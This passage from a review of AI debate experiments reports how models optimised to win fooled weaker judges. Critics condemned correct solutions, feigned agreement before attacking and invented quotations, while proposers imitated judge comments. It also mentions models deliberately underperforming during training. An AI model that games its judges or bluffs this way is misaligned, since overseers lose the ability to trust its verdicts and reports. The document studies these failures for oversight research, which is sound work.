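In all these studies, the researchers decided which answer each debater had to defend. This let them measure accuracy, but it also meant that a dishonest debater couldn't look for the most defensible lie or change its answer when the debate went badly, as the liar could in one version of the 2018 digit experiment.

The AI debaters were also reluctant to lie or bad at it. Developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues found that they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Choosing more plausible wrong answers made this less common. In the New York study, judges questioning a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because it lied badly enough for judges to notice. Skilled people were far more dangerous in the same role,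 but lying took them effort. Dishonest human debaters often took longer to write their turns, and the software hid the delay so that judges couldn't use it as a clue.

In most of the studies, the debaters' advantage was information that the judge lacked. A judge who read the story could check everything the debaters said about it, but couldn't do the same for a proof or design they didn't understand. Carro and colleagues came closer to testing a general gap in ability by having people without specialist knowledge judge a strong model, but their questions were factual and didn't require several steps of reasoning.

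Finally, none of the debaters in these experiments had learned what wins from thousands of verdicts. The New York students had a leaderboard and feedback after each debate. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used another copy of the model to pick the most persuasive. Choosing among drafts favours the persuasive ones but doesn't change the model that writes them, so a strategy the model would almost never try on its own is unlikely to appear.

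## What language models do when optimised to win debates

Judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's errors as a reader, doesn't require skill in the subject being debated. A debater only has to find what the judge responds to, and optimisation is good at finding that. Researchers can optimise a language model to win by instructing it to, by generating many attempts and keeping the one the judge likes best, or by training the model on its wins and losses. Most of these experiments use a weaker model as the judge and questions with known answers, so researchers can check whether the winner argued for the correct answer.

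### Debaters that only follow instructions

In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended tests of debate from reading comprehension to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that include images. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

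Two years later, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results with nothing hidden from the judge. In this version, a proposer writes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones.

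| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change from consultancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +13.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.1 (may be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.7 (may be chance) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +6.3 |
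| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +2.3 (may be chance) |

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. A consultant's defence made judges more likely to accept a solution whether or not it was right, while a critic could give them a concrete reason to reject it, such as an input on which a program fails. Further rebuttals added little. The mathematics result for gpt-oss is less impressive than it looks, because the consultant's defence made that judge less accurate, and a full debate left it about as accurate as when it saw only the solution.

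*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an earlier account of the code and logic experiments, examined why two of the pairs didn't benefit. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

A dishonest critic could exploit that habit. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard questions, which probably explains part of the drop. But these critics could agree with a correct solution and were not told to mislead.

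Julian Michael, who led the New York University study of human debates, objected in a comment that Elasky and colleagues' setup was a grader with extra scaffolding, not adversarial debate, which he said oversight research needs to test. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they hoped to train models in both kinds of game.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

Best-of-N selection imitates some effects of training without changing the model. In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used it to optimise each side of a debate separately. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, which ruled each solution correct or incorrect. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. For each question, the group generated 50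 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. Each question therefore required about 52,500 texts and cost roughly $500.

The group then calculated what each debater would say under different amounts of pressure. If the judge ranks a solution r-th from the bottom out of N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the solution the judge rates highest has a 2% chance of being selected from one draw, 18% from ten and 33% from twenty. For critics, selection instead favours the critiques that most reduce the judge's confidence in the solution.

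Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge preferred raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles but lowered it on the programming questions, even as the judge approved more solutions. Adding a critic counteracted this drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on both tasks. These gains were larger than those from giving the proposer a similar amount of extra text to think in. On the Lean proofs, however, the proposer won more often with a rebuttal, but its solutions were correct less often, and extra thinking helped more than debate. Longer debates were therefore usually more resistant to judge hacking, but a rebuttal also gives the proposer another chance to persuade the judge of something false.

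Arcadia Alignment found no clear gain from optimising the critic as well as the proposer. An ordinary critique, written on instruction, did about as well as the most damaging of ten. The test could have missed a small benefit, because selecting strongly from a limited pool makes the estimates noisy, and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to matter. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but using the same critiques to find the harshest one added almost nothing, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

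One of the group's examples shows how hard it is to separate a good critique from a persuasive one. A program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a small network. For a network with only a starting point and its two neighbours, the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 as the answer and concluded that the formula happened to work in this case, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The group presents this as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the second. The stronger critique was right that the program was faulty but got the answer wrong itself.

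Because best-of-N selection treats each question separately, it can't show a debater learning a trick that works on every question.

### The first debaters trained to win

Reinforcement learning changes the model, repeatedly adjusting it so that rewarded outputs become more likely. In 2023, Anthropic applied it to debaters based on Claude 2. Each debater read a story that the judge couldn't see and wrote one argument for an assigned answer, without seeing the other side's argument. Software checked the quotations. Training made the debaters more convincing, and training the judge alongside them raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. But judges weren't clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger, and they were less accurate when one debater was much stronger than the other.

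Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find that better debaters helped the judge, though only slightly. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the same kind of question, with a second round in which each side could reply. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. The debaters learned to quote 96% more words from the story. Models trained as consultants learned to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. The debaters' success also carried over to a second judge much more reliably than the consultants', which suggests that the consultants had partly learned one judge's quirks.

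Little of this benefit came from refuting the opponent. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when they read speeches for both sides by consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Verified quotations gave the debaters an honest way to become more persuasive, and reading the opposing case helped judges notice unsupported claims.

A debater with no opponent can learn to win a judge's approval more often without giving better answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems with their reasoning suppressed, and rewarded them according to a model judge's verdict. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a strict panel from three families still accepted 55% of them. Carro and colleagues tried panels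 of three to seven AI judges on ordinary debates and found no significant gain in accuracy, although weighted voting helped groups of people.

### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

In a debate experiment published in July 2026, judge hacking developed during training. A team at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. One copy of the model proposed a solution and another criticised it. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or, in a second set of runs, the original Qwen model. Neither judge changed during training.

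The team compared two forms of debate. In the shorter one, the judge decided after the proposal and one critique. In the longer one, the proposer answered the critique and the critic replied before the judge decided. The critic had the last word in both. For comparison, the team also did two runs without a critic. It expected the best results from rewarding the proposer for correct answers, and the worst from rewarding it only for persuading the judge.

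Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate ended between the two reference points, as hoped. With the Qwen judge, the methods differed little because that judge could already recognise nearly all correct and incorrect solutions when training began.

Even as the solutions improved, the Llama judge's verdicts in the longer debates became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

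The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. It repeatedly said that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a full proof. That complaint also raises the standard the solution has to meet, since a solution can reach the right answer without being a complete proof.

In the longer debates, the critic added a second strategy. It began by saying that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its final turn. Agreeing first may have made the critic more credible. It also gave the proposer nothing to rebut until the critic's final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The experiment doesn't show which effect mattered more.

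The MATS team blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution but never for being honest about a correct one. The critic also had the advantage of speaking last, when nobody could reply. The team suggested penalising the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides write their closing statements simultaneously. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. The MATS team didn't know whether such changes would make debate robust or merely uncover subtler problems.

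Training against a judge that rejects many correct solutions can still improve the proposer's solutions, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that do better than the others. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still score higher on average, so training makes them more likely. The training signal disappears only when the judge becomes equally likely to accept correct and wrong solutions.

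This was a small experiment. The published curves come from one random seed, and the team had spent more effort on the debaters' instructions, which included an appeal to seek the truth, than on the consultant's. The experiment is good evidence that these strategies can arise without anyone asking for them, but it doesn't show how often they would.

### Google DeepMind's word limits

A month later, Kenton and colleagues reported that debate could keep the judge reliable for much longer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The model played both proposer and critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the proposer's final answer was correct. It voted eight times, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the proposer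 gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both debaters could reason privately at length, but the critic lost reward if its visible critique exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

When the team trained the proposer without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

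Training with a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain was only two percentage points, and the reported confidence in it is too high because the analysis treated several attempts at the same question as independent. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers wouldn't know when to stop training on a task with no answer key, so they would need a method that still works if they train too long.

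The critic still used some of the tricks seen in the MATS experiment. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In one version, it was told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode these instructions and it ended up behaving just like a critic told to argue against every solution. When allowed 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

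In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic demanded that the judge reject a solution because of some catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote much more and won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

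Weakening the judge made the critic more dishonest. When the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving the proposer a rebuttal raised accuracy considerably, to nearly what the normal judge had achieved without a rebuttal. The proposer, now speaking last, also resorted to capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because the rebuttal exposed some of the bluffs.

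Two further experiments suggest why the critic learned to use tricks. In one, the team used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. In the other, the team trained on a fifth of the problems, and the results suggested that learning to persuade the judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. A proof idea may solve only one problem, but if confident language sways the judge, it will probably do so on every problem.

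The table compares this experiment with the one at MATS.

| | MATS experiment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the original version of the debaters' model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability before training | Hard enough to leave clear room for improvement |
| Length of a critique | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words | 50 to 150 words |
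| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or the proposer in runs with a rebuttal |
| Judge's reliability | Fell as it rejected more correct solutions | Stayed stable for much longer than without a critic |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then stayed near its peak |

Kenton and colleagues think the MATS problems were too easy for the model, which led the MATS team to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. The difference in length limits may matter as much, given what happened when Kenton and colleagues removed theirs. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so the reason for the different outcomes is uncertain.

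Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, an untrained critic was usually enough. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't learn were no better than having no critic, and concluded that the two sides must learn together. Both results could be correct, because an untrained critic may cope with a proposer that selects the best of ten or twenty attempts but not with one that spends thousands of debates learning how to get past it.

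### Training prover-estimator debate

The experiments with proposers and critics used none of the protocols designed to stop obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in one such protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one side divides a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The debaters were Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, answering questions about long stories. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final subclaims.

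In each training round, the researchers adjusted the estimator so that its probabilities better matched those verdicts. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues had recommended, they adjusted the prover less often, every fifth round. They rewarded it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching the correct answer.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. In a sample debate, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, the next was barely related to the first, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%.

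Guan and Hou attribute this to incoherent subclaims, which made the final verdicts noisy. The estimator therefore learned poorly and gave the prover no useful reward. They conclude that training can fail to find a strategy that is the best one in theory. This is plausible, since even in theory the prover's guaranteed advantage from honesty is very small.

But the experiment is weak evidence about the protocol. A run of 100 rounds gave the prover only about 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds, and the models struggled to write sensible subclaims. Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't only a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among its likely causes. Their abstract describes debaters converging on strategies that exploit the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely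 changed.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because users may see only the trained model's opening answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest case regardless of the facts. Debate is working as intended if the critic's lies force the proposer to write solutions that can withstand any attack.

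Their results give this view some support. When they told the critic to mislead the judge, it invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. The MATS proposer also kept improving as its critic became less honest. Accepting a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a correct one. As Elasky and colleagues point out, accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that faulty reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

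The MATS team found the argument appealing but still thought the baseless criticism might be their most important finding. If the critic wins against every solution, including correct ones, the proposer has less and less incentive to be right. Limiting the critic to 150 words also creates a problem, because the proposer can then earn rewards for solutions whose flaws take longer to explain.

Another concern is that the proposer and the critic are the same model. Kenton and colleagues want to prevent reward hacking partly because a model rewarded for cheating on one task may become more willing to cheat elsewhere. Rewarding the critic for inventing quotations could likewise make the model more willing to cheat elsewhere, including as the proposer. The team reports that the proposer didn't pick up the worst hacking seen in the runs without a critic, but it hasn't yet tested whether debate training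 affects deception or other dishonest behaviour outside the debates. Using separate models would reduce the risk but require twice as much memory.

The critic's honesty matters directly when developers use debate to check finished work. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues, for example, relies on repeated debates about whether a research paper is sound. A critic that has learned to condemn everything would make this check useless, because good papers would fail along with bad ones.

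Developers can avoid rewarding a critic for persuasion when something other than the judge can verify its criticisms. *RLAC* (2025) describes a critic that names a specific test it expects the output to fail, such as an input for a program. A separate validator runs the test, and the critic earns a reward only if the output fails, so harsh language doesn't help it. But debate is most needed for tasks where such checks are hard to find.

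### No sign of obfuscated arguments, and little chance of seeing them

None of these experiments reported an obfuscated argument, but this is only slightly reassuring. The mathematics debates had no recursion, and the solutions were short enough for the critic to read in full. Guan and Hou used recursion but kept the debates shallow and didn't measure obfuscation. Arnesen and colleagues warned in 2024 that stronger models might still discover such arguments.

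Simpler tricks may also have made obfuscated arguments unnecessary. Using capital letters, inventing quotations and changing position late in a debate are easier to learn, and training tends to find whatever works first. If developers block these tricks, models may start using obfuscated arguments, as OpenAI's human debaters did.

An obfuscated argument would also be hard to recognise in the transcripts, because an honest critic's objection would be as vague as the baseless criticism of correct solutions. In one set of instructions, Kenton and colleagues encouraged vague suspicion. They told the critic that if it couldn't find an error, it should not suggest that the solution was correct, because it might have missed something, and should direct the judge to the part most worth checking.

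All of these results also depend on both debaters trying to win, which a model that deliberately underperformed during training would not be doing.

A proper test would need flaws that the researchers know about but that are too hard for either debater to find. Guan and Hou propose debates with many levels, hidden errors and subclaims that are much harder to check than to write. They would run this test only after ordinary prover-estimator training works, and so far it hasn't.
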